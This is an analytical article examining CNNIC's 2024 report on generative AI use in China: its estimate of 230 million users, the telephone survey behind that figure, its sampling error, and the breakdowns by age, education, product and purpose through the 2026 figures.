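# CNNIC's 2024 report on generative AI use in China

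## What the report is and who produced it

*生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2024）* ("Generative AI Application Development Report (2024)"), by Wang, Hao and colleagues, was the first report devoted to generative AI from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the state body that publishes China's half-yearly internet statistics. It estimated in November 2024 that 230 million people in China, or 16.4% of the whole population, had used a generative AI product by June of that year. These products, such as ChatGPT and Baidu's Ernie Bot, produce text, images, sound, video or code on request.

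News outlets immediately picked up the figure of 230 million users and kept using it for months. Xinhua's *Generative AI product user base in China reaches 230 mln* (2024), dated the day after the release, put it in the headline. People's Daily Online's *Generative AI reshapes various industries in China* (2025) still opened with it in February 2025, when it was eight months old. The figure was probably popular largely because it was convenient, as a single number for the whole country from an office that already supplied the standard count of China's internet users. Other parts of the state soon published similar totals. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), an annual report on the digital economy, gives about 250 million users at the end of 2024, or one in every 5.6 Chinese people.

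CNNIC's 2026 edition, as summarised in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026), puts the number of users in June 2026 at more than three times the 2024 report's 230 million, and at over half the population.

Wang and colleagues define generative AI as the branch of AI that produces text, images, sound, video, code and other content using algorithms, models and rules. A footnote adds that people often confuse it with large language models, which the authors treat as one category of generative AI, the one concerned with natural language. They don't follow this definition very strictly. Page 3 gives 16.4% as the penetration rate of AI "represented by large models", while page 21 gives it as the share of the population that has used generative AI products. Some of the business cases also fit the definition badly, such as software that spots smoke at a gas facility or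 retimes a traffic light, which doesn't produce content in any ordinary sense.

### CNNIC and its ministry

CNNIC began as a technical office and largely remains one. According to its institutional history page, *Brand Culture*, a computer network centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set it up in June 1997, on the decision of an office under the State Council (China's cabinet). In 2000 the Ministry of Information Industry made it the registry for Chinese domain names. It runs the .cn domain, which held 19.56 million names in June 2024.

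Today CNNIC answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the successor of the ministry that gave it the registry. A company profile on the recruitment site Jobui describes it as a research institution directly under that ministry, whose duties range from internet infrastructure security to digital economy research. CNNIC's own reports fit this description. In the preface to *第54次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2024), the 54th edition of its Statistical Report, CNNIC thanks the industry ministry first for guidance, then the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Bureau of Statistics and the Communist Youth League. It keeps the same order in *第55次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2025), where it also calls itself the "national team" for basic internet resources.

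The regulator, not CNNIC or its ministry, keeps the list of services that have completed a filing (*bei'an*), the procedure a public generative AI service goes through before launch. CNNIC's counts of filed services therefore rely on another agency's records. CNNIC's parent ministry is also responsible for developing the industry whose uptake CNNIC measures. This isn't evidence that anyone altered the figures, but it may help explain the report's tone, as in a first-chapter section heading about a favourable financing environment giving generative AI wings.

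CNNIC could produce a national estimate because of its Statistical Report, which first came out in November 1997 and is published twice a year. The reports cover basic internet resources such as domain names and IP addresses, the number of people online, and what they do there. CNNIC (2024) announced that China had nearly 1.1 billion internet users in June 2024, or 78.0% of the population. Of these users, 95.5% watched short videos and 50.3% had ordered food for delivery.

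The 16.4% figure comes from this same operation. Wang and colleagues attribute it in a footnote to the 54th Statistical Report, which CNNIC published in August. If the footnote is right, the best-known finding of the November report was already three months old. Few readers outside China would have noticed it in August, because CNNIC's English announcement covered short video, appliance trade-ins and mobile payments but didn't mention generative AI.

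### Release and authors

CNNIC launched the report in Beijing on 30 November 2024, at the fifth China Internet Infrastructure Resources Conference. Adminso's *The "Generative Artificial Intelligence Application Development Report (2024)" Released* (2024) lists the conference hosts as CNNIC, the Internet Society of China and the Computer Network Information Center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the centre that founded CNNIC in 1997. Most of the conference was not about chatbots. Zhang's *中国生成式人工智能产品用户规模达2.3亿人* (2024), a trade newspaper article, mentions two new bodies announced there, a committee on basic internet resources and a working group against phishing.

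The opening pages name an editorial board under Liu Yulin, CNNIC's director, with Zhang Xiao as his deputy and three further members. They also list a writing group of five: Wang Changqing, Hao Liyang, Guo Yue, Xie Sixian and Wu Zhimin. Wang Changqing, the lead author, heads CNNIC's policy and international cooperation institute, and policy takes up a good deal of the report. At the conference, he spoke about the growth of the industry and presented a report on it. The Xinhua reporter Wang (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, names the same institute as the publisher of the 2026 edition, which it released at the seventh of these conferences.

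The board is responsible for a whole series, *Gongxin dongcha*, roughly "Industry and Information Technology Insights". *Gongxin* is the everyday abbreviation for both the ministry and its field. The board also signed the preface, where it begins with the 75th anniversary of the People's Republic and quotes Xi Jinping on the importance of AI before explaining that the report is meant as a reference on the state of generative AI in China for government departments, industry bodies, experts and the general public.

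### Five chapters and about six pages of survey

The text is 40 pages long and has five chapters. The first is an overview that covers the history of the technology, from the statistical speech models of the last century to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and then the size of the Chinese industry, the provinces where filed services cluster, and investment in the industry. Much of the technical history is an extract from a Chinese journal article.

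In chapter two, Wang and colleagues list 16 national policy documents from 2016 to September 2024 and sort them into development plans, training of specialists, and standards. They see a shift from the first two categories towards the third, especially from 2023, and attribute it to ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, they explain, Chinese companies used AI mainly as a function inside other business processes. Afterwards AI came onto the market as a product in its own right, and the government turned to making rules for it. The rest of the chapter covers local government plans and other countries' AI policies, including the European Union's AI Act and strategies in the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

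The third chapter, on technology, describes a stack of four layers (chips, software frameworks, models and applications) that replaces the older three of chips, operating system and applications. It also describes the "data flywheel", in which a company collects data on how people use a model, retrains the model on it, and so attracts more use. The chapter also covers models that handle several kinds of data at once and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The authors cite no sources in the chapter's six pages, and the only footnote explains the term "IT stack". On the report's last page they thank Baidu's research centre for material on technology and related matters, which may partly explain the lack of citations.

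Chapter four is the longest, at 14 pages, and the only one with survey results about users. Its first part covers ordinary users and its second covers businesses, with boxed case studies ranging from traffic signals in the city of Guiyang to a language model that controls a telescope array. Chapter five describes five difficulties: computing power, which foreign export controls on advanced chips have made scarcer; good training data; uses in industry; trained people; and safety and ethics. The chapter makes a recommendation for each, including easier market entry for self-driving vehicles and having state-owned enterprises take the lead in running models on public cloud services.

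The survey results are on pages 21 to 26 of the 40-page report. About four of those six pages cover CNNIC's questions on generative AI products. Roughly another page is a case study of Baidu's document service, and the final page or so draws on a separate study, the fifth national survey of minors' internet use, whose questions were about AI in general.

The report's 32 footnotes roughly show where the other material came from. Eleven cite news sites, including four that cite Huanqiu, the website of the *Global Times* newspaper. Four cite government websites, and another four only define a term. Most of the rest cite surveys, journal articles, market research and CNNIC's own compilations.

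### Three kinds of evidence

Xinhua's December 2024 story cited the report for 230 million users, more than 4,500 companies, a core industry worth nearly 600 billion yuan and over 190 models. These figures need different checks because they come from different sources. CNNIC estimated the number of users from a survey and took the figures for companies and industry value from a news site. The count of models depends on an official procedure.

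The survey results depend on whom CNNIC reached, how it worded the questions, and how it scaled the replies up to a population of 1.4 billion. The 2024 report gives no sample size or margin of error. Results can also be misinterpreted afterwards, as the minors' survey illustrates. In chapter four, 55.5% is the share of young internet users who have come across AI while online. In chapter five, the same figure is given as the share who rely mainly on teaching themselves online, and is used as evidence that schools are falling short. But the answers in the original chart add up to almost 200%, so respondents could evidently pick several, and none of the options mentioned studying.

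Administrative counts have no sampling error because they count every entry on a list. Their errors come from dates and definitions. Chapter one gives two totals for filed generative AI services, more than 190 on page 3 and 309 on page 4. The smaller total is for July 2024 and comes from a news report, while the larger is for November and comes from the regulator's list. Neither total measures use, because a filing records only that a provider has completed a procedure.

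CNNIC counted local AI plans itself and explains its method. It searched local government websites for policy documents issued between January 2023 and September 2024 with "artificial intelligence" in the title, and found them for 16 provincial-level regions. In four of these (Yunnan, Jiangsu, Henan and Sichuan), the document is a city's plan, not the province's. CNNIC discloses this, and readers can check it against the report's table, which they can't do for most of the report's figures.

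**Compiled industry figures** are the weakest of the three as a group, but their quality varies. One of the better ones is total AI investment in the first nine months of 2024, which CNNIC compiled from publicly reported deals and, by its own account, partly extrapolated. The 4,500 companies and the 600 billion yuan come from a Huanqiu article published ten days before the launch, so their reliability depends on that article's source. The claim that a model cut some data work in Beijing's Haidian district government from three days to one minute comes from the same site. Wang and colleagues don't mention who timed it or whether the results were as good. In the box on self-driving taxis, they write that automated vehicles in China have one fourteenth of the accident claims rate of human drivers, but cite only "data" as the source.

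## How CNNIC arrived at 230 million users

The figure of 230 million comes from the telephone survey that CNNIC runs for its Statistical Report, mainly to count internet users. In June 2024, CNNIC also used the survey to ask about generative AI. The 2024 report has no section on method, so readers who want to check the figure need the first appendix of the 54th Statistical Report.

### The telephone survey

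The survey covers residents of mainland China aged six and over who have a mobile phone, or a landline at home or in a dormitory. CNNIC samples mobile and landline numbers separately. It also samples each of the 31 provincial-level regions separately, and divides the interviews within a region among its cities in proportion to their population. To choose mobile numbers in a city, it takes every local prefix, adds random four-digit endings and calls the resulting numbers in random order. It does much the same for landlines, but calls only residential ones. Interviewers use a computer-assisted system.

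This is a reasonable way to reach a whole country. A web questionnaire would have missed the 310 million people who weren't online in June 2024, and an app company has data only on its own customers.

CNNIC then weights the answers on several characteristics at once to match population data from provincial statistics offices. If people in their twenties made up 10% of the sample but 13% of the population, for example, each of their answers would count 1.3 times. The appendix doesn't list the characteristics. Finally, CNNIC multiplies the resulting share of users, 16.4%, by a population of 1.41 billion to get 231 million, which it rounds to 230 million. The 1.41 billion includes children under six, whom the interviewers never called, so the estimate in effect treats them all as non-users.

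The appendix has a heading for sample size, but under it CNNIC lists only the regions covered, with no number of interviews. It does state a maximum error of 0.67 percentage points for shares such as internet penetration, at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample, the error is largest when the share is 50%, so the smallest sample that would give this maximum is

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.0067² ≈ 21,400.

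The real sample is probably larger, because weighting usually reduces precision somewhat. A footnote in CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), the 57th edition of the Statistical Report, is at least consistent with this. The December 2025 round included more than 10,000 company employees, who are only part of the population.

### Sampling error and other errors

With 21,400 interviews, the margin of error for the generative AI figure is

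1.96 × √(0.164 × 0.836 / 21,400) ≈ 0.005,

or half a percentage point, which is about 7 million people either way. This assumes that CNNIC put the question to the whole sample, which it doesn't state.

The half-point margin of error covers only chance variation in who was sampled. It doesn't account for people who don't answer or who hang up, for faulty memory, or for the effect of question wording. CNNIC gives no response rate. People with both a landline and a mobile have two chances of getting a call, and the appendix doesn't explain how CNNIC corrects for that. It also doesn't explain how interviewers reached six-year-olds, or whether a parent answered for them.

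CNNIC assumes that almost no one without any phone uses the internet, citing a study from the end of 2005. This assumption is probably harmless, and it looks safer now than it did then, because CNNIC puts mobile phone ownership at 99.2% of individuals in June 2024.

CNNIC's other results suggest that the real errors are well above half a percentage point. Between December 2023 and June 2024, rural internet penetration fell from 66.5% to 63.8%, which would mean that about 21 million rural people stopped using the internet in six months. By December 2024 it was 67.4%, which CNNIC calculated with new rural population data. Over the same three rounds, the number of people using online medical services went from 414 million to 365 million and back to 418 million. Both series were lowest in June 2024, the round that produced the 16.4% figure. Some of this change may be real, but a good part of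 it looks like noise or changes in the weights.

CNNIC also published a second, higher figure for internet use. An appendix table in the 55th Statistical Report puts the share of individuals using the internet in June 2024 at 91.5%, against 78.0% in the phone survey. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, uses this indicator to compare countries. CNNIC mentions other countries' usual practice but says little else about how it calculated the figure. The gap is about 190 million people. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, the phone survey misses many light internet users, and the count of generative AI users may be somewhat low too. The effect on that count is probably small, though, because people who rarely use the internet are unlikely to use generative AI.

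The best argument for the survey is that CNNIC describes its procedure in almost the same words in each edition. A constant bias distorts the figure in any one edition more than the trend across editions.

### What the interviewers asked

In a footnote, Wang and colleagues explain that interviewers gave respondents product names, such as ChatGPT, Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, instead of asking whether they had heard of or used "generative AI products". This was sensible, because the technical term would have confused many respondents, and some might have said yes while thinking of a smart speaker. But the answers depend on which names people heard, and CNNIC doesn't print the full list. Someone who had only used a chatbot not on the list might well have said no.

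According to the survey, about 350 million people, or 24.8% of the population, said they had heard of such products, and 230 million, or 16.4%, said they had used one. A year and a half after the launch of ChatGPT, three-quarters of the population hadn't heard of these products, at least by the names used in the survey. About two-thirds of those who had heard of them had also used one. That's a high proportion, perhaps because many people learned the names by trying the products.

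The 2024 report counts people who "have used" generative AI and sets no time limit, so someone who tried it once in early 2023 counts the same as a daily user. The total also doesn't separate paying users from non-paying users.

The count probably also misses most use of AI inside other products. According to the 54th Statistical Report, AI generated 11% of Baidu's search results in the first half of 2024, when China had 824 million search engine users. A person who read one of those results had in a sense used generative AI, but would have had little reason to say yes when an interviewer asked about Ernie Bot. The 230 million are therefore best understood as people who knew they had used a generative AI product.

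### One in six people, one in five internet users

The 230 million users are 16.4% of China's whole population, or about one person in six. They are 20.9% of the country's 1.0997 billion internet users in June 2024, or slightly more than one in five. In the South China Morning Post article *China’s generative AI users reach 230 million*, Deng confuses the two shares by writing of "one in every six users" in the world's biggest internet market.

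The mistake is easy to make because Wang and colleagues switch denominators with little warning. They give totals as shares of the population, but figures for age groups, education levels and individual products as shares of internet users.

The age figures can also be used to check the total. Weighting each age group's usage rate by its share of internet users in the 54th Statistical Report gives an overall rate of 20.6%, or about 227 million people. Rounding can explain the difference from 230 million, so the headline figure and the age chart evidently come from the same data.

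### From 230 million to 700 million

CNNIC has published a new total every six months since. *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (王, 郝 and colleagues, 2025), the second edition of the report, gives the figure for June 2025, and the Statistical Reports give the figures for each December. The June 2026 figure comes from press summaries of the third edition.

| Date | Users | Share of population | Basis of the count |
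|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 230 million | 16.4% | "Have used"; no period stated |
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.7% | No period stated |
| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | Used in the past six months |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | Used in the past six months |
| June 2026 | Over 700 million | Above 50% | "By calculation" |

The first increase, from 230 to 249 million, may not be real. At 1.3 percentage points, it is larger than sampling error alone should produce. But in the same six months, the share of people who had *heard of* generative AI products fell by the same amount, from 24.8% to 23.5% (331 million people). People don't forget products like ChatGPT that quickly, so either the survey's list of product names changed or its results can shift by that much without a real change.

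The age check reproduces CNNIC's total for June 2024 but not for December. The 55th Statistical Report gives usage rates only up to age 59. If people aged 60 and over used these products at the same rate as in June, the December total would be about 218 million, some 30 million short of the published 249 million. Making up the difference would require a quarter of internet users in that age group to have used generative AI, more than twice the rate among people in their fifties. CNNIC doesn't address the discrepancy. It seems safest to treat the number of users as roughly flat in the second half of 2024.

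The next increase, of 266 million users, is far too large to be noise of the kind described above. Xinhua reported it in *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025).

A change of definition can't explain the growth either. In a footnote, 王 and colleagues define penetration as the share of the population that used a generative AI product or service in the past six months. If "have used" in 2024 meant "have ever used", the 2024 figure includes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so applying the six-month rule would lower it and make the growth look even faster. CNNIC may also have meant six months all along, since it defines an internet user that way, but not said so until 2025. Its chart shows 17.7% and 36.5% side by side with no note of a break in the series.

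王 and colleagues credit the rise to two chatbots, Doubao, from ByteDance, and DeepSeek, from the company of the same name. Usage figures support this. DeepSeek's R1 model came out in January 2025, and the app passed 30 million daily users worldwide in under 20 days. By June, 62.0% of China's generative AI users, or about 319 million people, had used DeepSeek in the previous six months. That is more than the whole increase, so some of them must already have been using other products. Doubao had reached about 372 million users.

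Part of the jump could still come from the interviewers' list. Doubao isn't among the examples CNNIC gives for 2024, and if interviewers didn't mention it then, the earlier totals missed people who used only Doubao. CNNIC hasn't published enough to estimate the size of this effect.

The June 2025 survey probably also overcounted young users. People aged 19 and under made up 33.8% of its total of 515 million, or about 174 million. Going by CNNIC's age tables for the Decembers before and after, that would be between 85% and 94% of all internet users aged 6 to 19. Half a year later the number of young users had apparently dropped to 159 million, while the total had risen by 87 million. It seems unlikely that schoolchildren gave up chatbots in the autumn of 2025. Even an error of 20 or 30 million, though, would leave most of the jump to 515 million in place.

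By December 2025 the category had become wider, or at least more explicit. CNNIC now reports on assistants built into phones, which 41.4% of generative AI users had used, and on AI plug-ins inside other apps, which 22.8% had used. Wider coverage might have inflated the total, but by at most about 84 million people (14% of users), since the other 86.0% had used a dedicated generative AI app. Excluding those 84 million would still leave 518 million users.

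The latest figure may not come from a new round of interviews. Wang reports it with the phrase "by calculation". According to a summary by China Central Television (2026), the 2026 edition found that 76.0% of users ask questions, 47.8% work with images or video, 37.6% with text, and 32.5% with work summaries, minutes or slides. All four percentages are identical to those from the December 2025 survey. CNNIC may have produced a new total and reused that survey's results for purposes of use, but the percentages would also match if it had projected the total forward from December. "Over 700 million" and "above 50%" are nearly the same claim, because half the population is about 703 million.

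Liu Yulin, CNNIC's director, told reporters that the surge in 2025 showed a shift from trial use to everyday use, according to China Daily (2025). The survey total can't show that, because it counts someone who asked DeepSeek one question during the Spring Festival and never opened it again as a user in June 2025, the same as someone who works with it all day.

Data on time spent are more useful here. The 57th Statistical Report gives figures for December 2025 from QuestMobile, a company that measures app traffic. Average monthly use was 143.2 minutes (less than five minutes a day) for AI companies' own apps, 34.7 minutes for plug-ins and 5.7 minutes for phone makers' assistants. So built-in assistants increase the number of users but add very little to actual use.

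### Accounts and app traffic

Other official totals are much higher than CNNIC's because they count accounts. The internet regulator counted 600 million registered users at the end of 2024, while CNNIC's survey found 249 million people using the products. 王 and colleagues cite a news report that personal registrations had passed 3.1 billion by July 2025, based on "incomplete statistics". That is more than two accounts for every person in China and about six for each of the 515 million users.

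These figures don't contradict the survey. Someone who signs up for Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi counts as three registered users, and the accounts are still counted after that person stops using them. A provider can count its own accounts exactly but can't tell which of its users also have accounts elsewhere. For the same reasons, registrations are a poor guide to growth. Between the two dates, they rose about fivefold, while the number of people using the products roughly doubled.

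App traffic is a better outside check, although the available figures are for 2026, not mid-2024. TechNode (2026) reports QuestMobile's estimate that apps built around AI had 499 million monthly active users in China in May 2026, up 85.4% from a year earlier. That implies about 269 million in May 2025, roughly half of CNNIC's total for June 2025.

Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. QuestMobile counts people who opened an app within one month, while CNNIC uses a six-month window. QuestMobile also measures AI plug-ins and phone makers' built-in assistants separately, and its app count leaves out people who only use a website. These differences should all make CNNIC's number larger, which it is. The top three apps alone had 382, 167 and 130 million monthly users, or 679 million in total, so many people must use more than one.

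The two measures have also moved closer together. QuestMobile's monthly figure rose from about half of CNNIC's total in mid-2025 to about 70% a year later. If both series are roughly right, a growing share of users now use these products every month. This supports Liu's claim better than the user count he based it on, though it concerns the year after the surge.

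## Who used generative AI, which products they used and for what

China had 230 million generative AI users, but rates of use varied widely by age and education. By June 2024, 40.5% of internet users in their twenties had used a generative AI product, compared with 5.4% of those aged 60 and over. The rate was 44.0% among people with a college education and 14.1% among everyone else.

### Age and education

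The table lists the usage rate that Wang and colleagues give for each age group and that group's share of internet users in CNNIC's 54th Statistical Report. Multiplying the rate by the share and by the total of 1.0997 billion internet users gives a rough number of generative AI users in each group.

| Age | Share of internet users | Usage rate | Estimated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and under | 17.1% | 29.1% | 55 million |
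| 20–29 | 13.5% | 40.5% | 60 million |
| 30–39 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 50 million |
| 40–49 | 16.7% | 17.1% | 31 million |
| 50–59 | 19.0% | 10.4% | 22 million |
| 60 and over | 14.3% | 5.4% | 8 million |

The overall rate is the weighted sum of the usage rates:

0.171 × 29.1 + 0.135 × 40.5 + 0.193 × 23.7 + 0.167 × 17.1 + 0.190 × 10.4 + 0.143 × 5.4 ≈ 20.6%

People in their twenties had the highest rate of use, but they are a fairly small part of China's online population, and almost half of all users were 30 or older. The steepest fall in use is from 40.5% for people in their twenties to 23.7% for those in their thirties, although Wang and colleagues, who give these figures, place the clear drop at age 40, where the combined rate is 11.4%.

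The rate of use rose with education, from 10.8% for people with primary schooling or less to 12.8% for junior secondary, 20.5% for senior secondary (including vocational schools) and 44.0% for college and above. Wang and colleagues write that age and education affected people's willingness to use these products. The published results don't fully support this, because they only cover actual use and don't separate the effect of education from that of age or occupation. A person with only primary schooling may be nine years old or seventy, and a graduate is more likely to have a desk job that involves writing reports. CNNIC didn't publish a breakdown by education within each age group, which would help separate the effects of the two.

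The 54th Statistical Report doesn't break internet users down by education either, but the share with a college education can be estimated from rates of generative AI use. The rate was 44.0% among college-educated internet users, 14.1% among the rest and 20.9% overall. This implies that about 23% of internet users have a college education and that they make up a little under half of generative AI users, or some 110 million people.

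That proportion soon fell. According to 王 and colleagues, 28.9% of users in June 2025 had a bachelor's degree or higher and 8.6% had a junior college diploma, or 37.5% in total. CNNIC's 57th Statistical Report gives a combined share of 38.6% for December 2025. So most of the growth after June 2024 came from people without higher education, though many of them were still at school. The 2025 figures for young users also have problems.

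### Town and country, men and women

The 2024 report does not break down generative AI use by gender or by urban and rural residence. The lack of an urban-rural breakdown matters more because internet access was so uneven. In June 2024, 85.3% of people in urban areas were online, compared with 63.8% in rural areas. If urban and rural internet users had taken up generative AI at the same rate, 17.8% of the urban population and 13.3% of the rural population would have used it, though the real gap was probably wider.

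CNNIC's 56th Statistical Report (*第 56 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告*) put internet access at 84.9% in urban areas and 69.2% in rural areas as of June 2025. Neither the 2025 report nor the generative AI chapter of the 57th Statistical Report gives a rural usage rate for AI. The closest figure in the chapter is the share of users who were farm, forestry and fishery workers, which was 2.3%, or about 14 million people, in December 2025. This isn't a rural usage figure, since students, shopkeepers and pensioners also live in villages.

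CNNIC's figures on digital skills give a better hint, and suggest that rural internet users were less likely than urban ones to use chatbots. In December 2025, 57.8% of urban users were proficient in at least one skill, such as copying and pasting, installing software or telling true information from false, compared with 33.2% of rural users.

In the later editions, women were 52.4% of generative AI users in June 2025 and 49.7% in December, both slightly above their share of internet users. The difference between the two rounds is small and may well be noise.

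### Which products people had used

Wang and colleagues chart five products for June 2024 as shares of all internet users: Baidu's Ernie Bot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, 360 Zhinao from the security company 360, and Spark from the speech technology company iFlytek. 王 and colleagues chart five products for June 2025 as shares of *generative AI* users, who were by then 45.9% of internet users. The last column below converts the 2025 figures to shares of all internet users.

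| Product | June 2024, share of internet users | June 2025, share of generative AI users | June 2025, share of internet users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot | 11.5% | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| ChatGPT | 7.0% | not charted | – |
| Gemini | 3.8% | not charted | – |
| 360 Zhinao | 3.7% | not charted | – |
| iFlytek Spark | 3.6% | not charted | – |
| Doubao | not charted | 72.2% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek | not charted | 62.0% | 28.4% |
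| Tencent Yuanbao | not charted | 16.5% | 7.6% |
| Kimi | not charted | 16.4% | 7.5% |

These percentages are the proportions of internet users who had used each product, not market shares, although Deng reports the 2024 figures as "share" and calls Ernie Bot the most frequently used product. The five rates for 2024 add up to 29.6%, but only 20.9% of internet users had used any generative AI product, so many people had tried more than one. CNNIC published no data on how often people used each product.

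Ernie Bot fell from about 126 million users to about 63 million, although its unconverted percentage rose from 11.5% to 12.2%. The six-month limit in the 2025 definition could explain part of this fall. Even so, if both surveys are roughly right, at least half of the people who had used Ernie Bot by mid-2024 didn't use it in the first half of 2025. The product's name may also be a small problem, because both CNNIC charts call it Wenxin Yiyan, but Deng gives its Chinese name in late 2024 as Wenxiaoyan, and some respondents may have known it only by that name.

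Doubao and Kimi don't appear in the 2024 chart, although Wang and colleagues list both in their first chapter among the main Chinese products. More surprisingly, Tongyi Qianwen is missing too, even though CNNIC says it was one of three examples that interviewers mentioned to respondents. The chart's title refers to "typical" products, but the report doesn't explain how CNNIC chose them. If they were the five with the highest rates, then Doubao, Kimi and Tongyi Qianwen each had fewer than about 40 million users. If CNNIC chose them in some other way, or never asked about Doubao, the chart doesn't support that limit. It is therefore weak evidence that Ernie Bot was the most used product in mid-2024, and Baidu, which makes Ernie Bot, supplied some of the report's material. The chart is better evidence that Ernie Bot had more users than ChatGPT, since CNNIC measured both.

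The 7.0% for ChatGPT amounts to about 77 million people, or a third of all generative AI users, although Deng points out that the service isn't officially available in China. Gemini, which isn't available either, had about 42 million users by the same calculation, more than either 360 Zhinao or Spark. Some of these people will have used a virtual private network or a website that passes questions on to a foreign model. Others may have tried ChatGPT just once, in early 2023. Some probably meant a different chatbot. ChatGPT was the best-known chatbot and is the first example in CNNIC's footnote, so respondents who had used a Chinese imitation, or couldn't remember the name of what they had used, might easily have said yes. CNNIC's data can't separate these groups. The 77 million are best taken as people who said they had used ChatGPT, and the number with an OpenAI account was presumably much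 smaller.

The 2025 chart contains only Chinese products, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT's users kept using it. China Daily (2025) reports from the same edition that domestic models are the first choice of more than 90% of users. A person can prefer Doubao and still use ChatGPT now and then, and CNNIC didn't publish a first-choice figure for 2024, so the 90% figure doesn't establish that the one-third of users who had tried ChatGPT a year earlier had switched.

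In June 2025, Doubao was the first choice of 47.1% of users, DeepSeek of 34.0%, and other products of 18.8%. Most people used several products. The five products' usage rates for that month add up to 179%, so on average each generative AI user had used at least 1.8 of them within six months. The average for the 2024 products is 1.4, even though that count may cover a longer period.

### What people used it for

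CNNIC also asked generative AI users about their purposes, and respondents could evidently name several. The wording below is that of 2024.

| Purpose | June 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 62.2% | 80.9% | 76.0% |
| Meeting minutes and slides | 31.5% | 29.7% | 32.5% |
| Leisure | 28.6% | 23.6% | 30.1% |
| Writing or processing text | 27.4% | 36.0% | 37.6% |
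| Making images and video | 25.6% | 33.0% | 47.8% |
| Everyday assistant | 25.2% | 30.0% | 30.6% |
| Help with code | 11.1% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

Question answering was the most common purpose in every round. Nearly four in ten users in 2024 did not report this use, which is strange because the products interviewers named were chatbots. Perhaps respondents took "answering questions" to mean looking up facts and counted other requests under a different heading. The categories also overlap. A person who asks a chatbot to draft slides is also producing text, and "everyday assistant" could cover almost anything.

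These are shares of a fast-growing total, so a purpose's share can fall even as many more people take it up. The share of users getting help with code fell from 11.1% to 10.8%, but their number rose from about 26 million to 65 million. By December 2025 they outnumbered the roughly 53 million internet users who told CNNIC they were proficient at writing programs. This is possible because many more people claimed a basic ability, and because getting a chatbot to write a script doesn't require proficiency.

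Image and video use grew fastest, from about 59 million people in June 2024 to 170 million a year later and 288 million in December 2025. The last two figures aren't fully comparable, because the survey option changed from "generate images and video" in June 2025 to "generate or process" them in December, which also covers retouching photos. The last increase, of 118 million, is larger than the growth in all generative AI users over the same six months, so unless the new wording accounts for the difference, many existing users must have started making images or video. CNNIC also widened the office category in December by adding work summaries to minutes and slides.

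The percentages that China Central Television reported from the 2026 edition were the same as in December 2025. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) gives the same figures, after rounding, for answers, images or video, and text, but has 36% instead of 32.5% for work summaries, minutes and slides. Either one of the outlets made a mistake or they quoted different numbers from the same edition. If 36% is right, CNNIC can't have reprinted the whole December chart. Neither set of figures shows a large shift in what people did with these products in the first half of 2026.

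Wang and colleagues write that only about three in ten users create content or use the products for leisure, but that what these users make reaches more than a hundred million people. They support this with a figure from the video site Bilibili, where over 80 million users a month watch content related to generative AI. That figure is below a hundred million, and it presumably includes tutorials and product reviews that people filmed rather than generated with AI.

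### Children, teenagers and the age figures for 2025

The 2024 report's findings on minors come from the separate national survey of minors' internet use. Of the minors online, 40.6% had heard of AI and were very interested in it, 43.0% had heard of it and weren't interested, and 16.4% hadn't heard of it. (The national penetration rate is also 16.4%, but the two figures are unrelated.) The questions concerned AI in general, so a child thinking of robots or face recognition would have said they had heard of it. Wang and colleagues conclude that minors have a clear interest in AI, although slightly more were uninterested than very interested. Respondents who were only mildly interested had no obvious answer to choose. Among teachers, 94.4% said that pupils needed to learn about AI.

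The sixth edition of that survey, from September 2024, did ask about generative AI, and 王 and colleagues report the results. Among schoolchildren online, 13.9% of those in primary school had used it, 23.2% in junior secondary, 26.1% in senior secondary and 19.6% in vocational schools. Of all minors online, 15.2% had used it to learn things outside the curriculum, the most common purpose, and 10.8% had used it for homework, the second most common. The school figures suggest that about a fifth of minors online had used generative AI, in which case around half of those users would have used it for homework.

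These rates are hard to reconcile with CNNIC's phone survey, which three months earlier had found a rate of 29.1% among internet users aged 19 and under, higher than the rate for any type of school. The phone survey's group also included 18- and 19-year-olds, many of them at university, but they probably don't account for the difference. If ages were spread fairly evenly, more than three-quarters of the 18- and 19-year-olds would have to have used generative AI, nearly twice the rate among people in their twenties. More likely, the two surveys reached different children or asked the question differently.

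The disagreement is much larger for users aged 19 and under, who numbered 174 million (33.8% of the total) in June 2025. CNNIC's age table for the same month puts 18.6% of its 1.1227 billion internet users in that group, or about 209 million people. The implied usage rate is 83%, a little below the earlier estimate from the December tables. Even if every internet user aged 10 to 19 had used generative AI, about 20 million of the 55 million younger children online would also have had to use it to reach 174 million. Yet applying the highest of the school rates, 26.1%, to all 209 million gives only 54 million users. 王 and colleagues print the school rates two pages after the 33.8% and don't comment on the difference.

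The two sets of figures are nine months apart, and Doubao and DeepSeek spread very quickly in that time, so a good part of the increase may be real. The rates for the other age groups, given below, are a further check. The 2025 rates are CNNIC's count of generative AI users in each age group divided by its count of internet users of the same age.

| Age | June 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
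| 19 and under | 29% | 83% | 78% |
| 20–29 | 41% | 75% | 89% |
| 30–39 | 24% | 48% | 64% |
| 40–49 | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| 50–59 | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| 60 and over | 5% | 13% | 18% |

June 2025 is the only round in which children and teenagers have a higher rate than people in their twenties, and theirs is the only rate that falls afterwards. This is further evidence that the June survey overcounted them, though the data don't show by how much. The December rate of 78% is also high for a group that includes six-year-olds, so it may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

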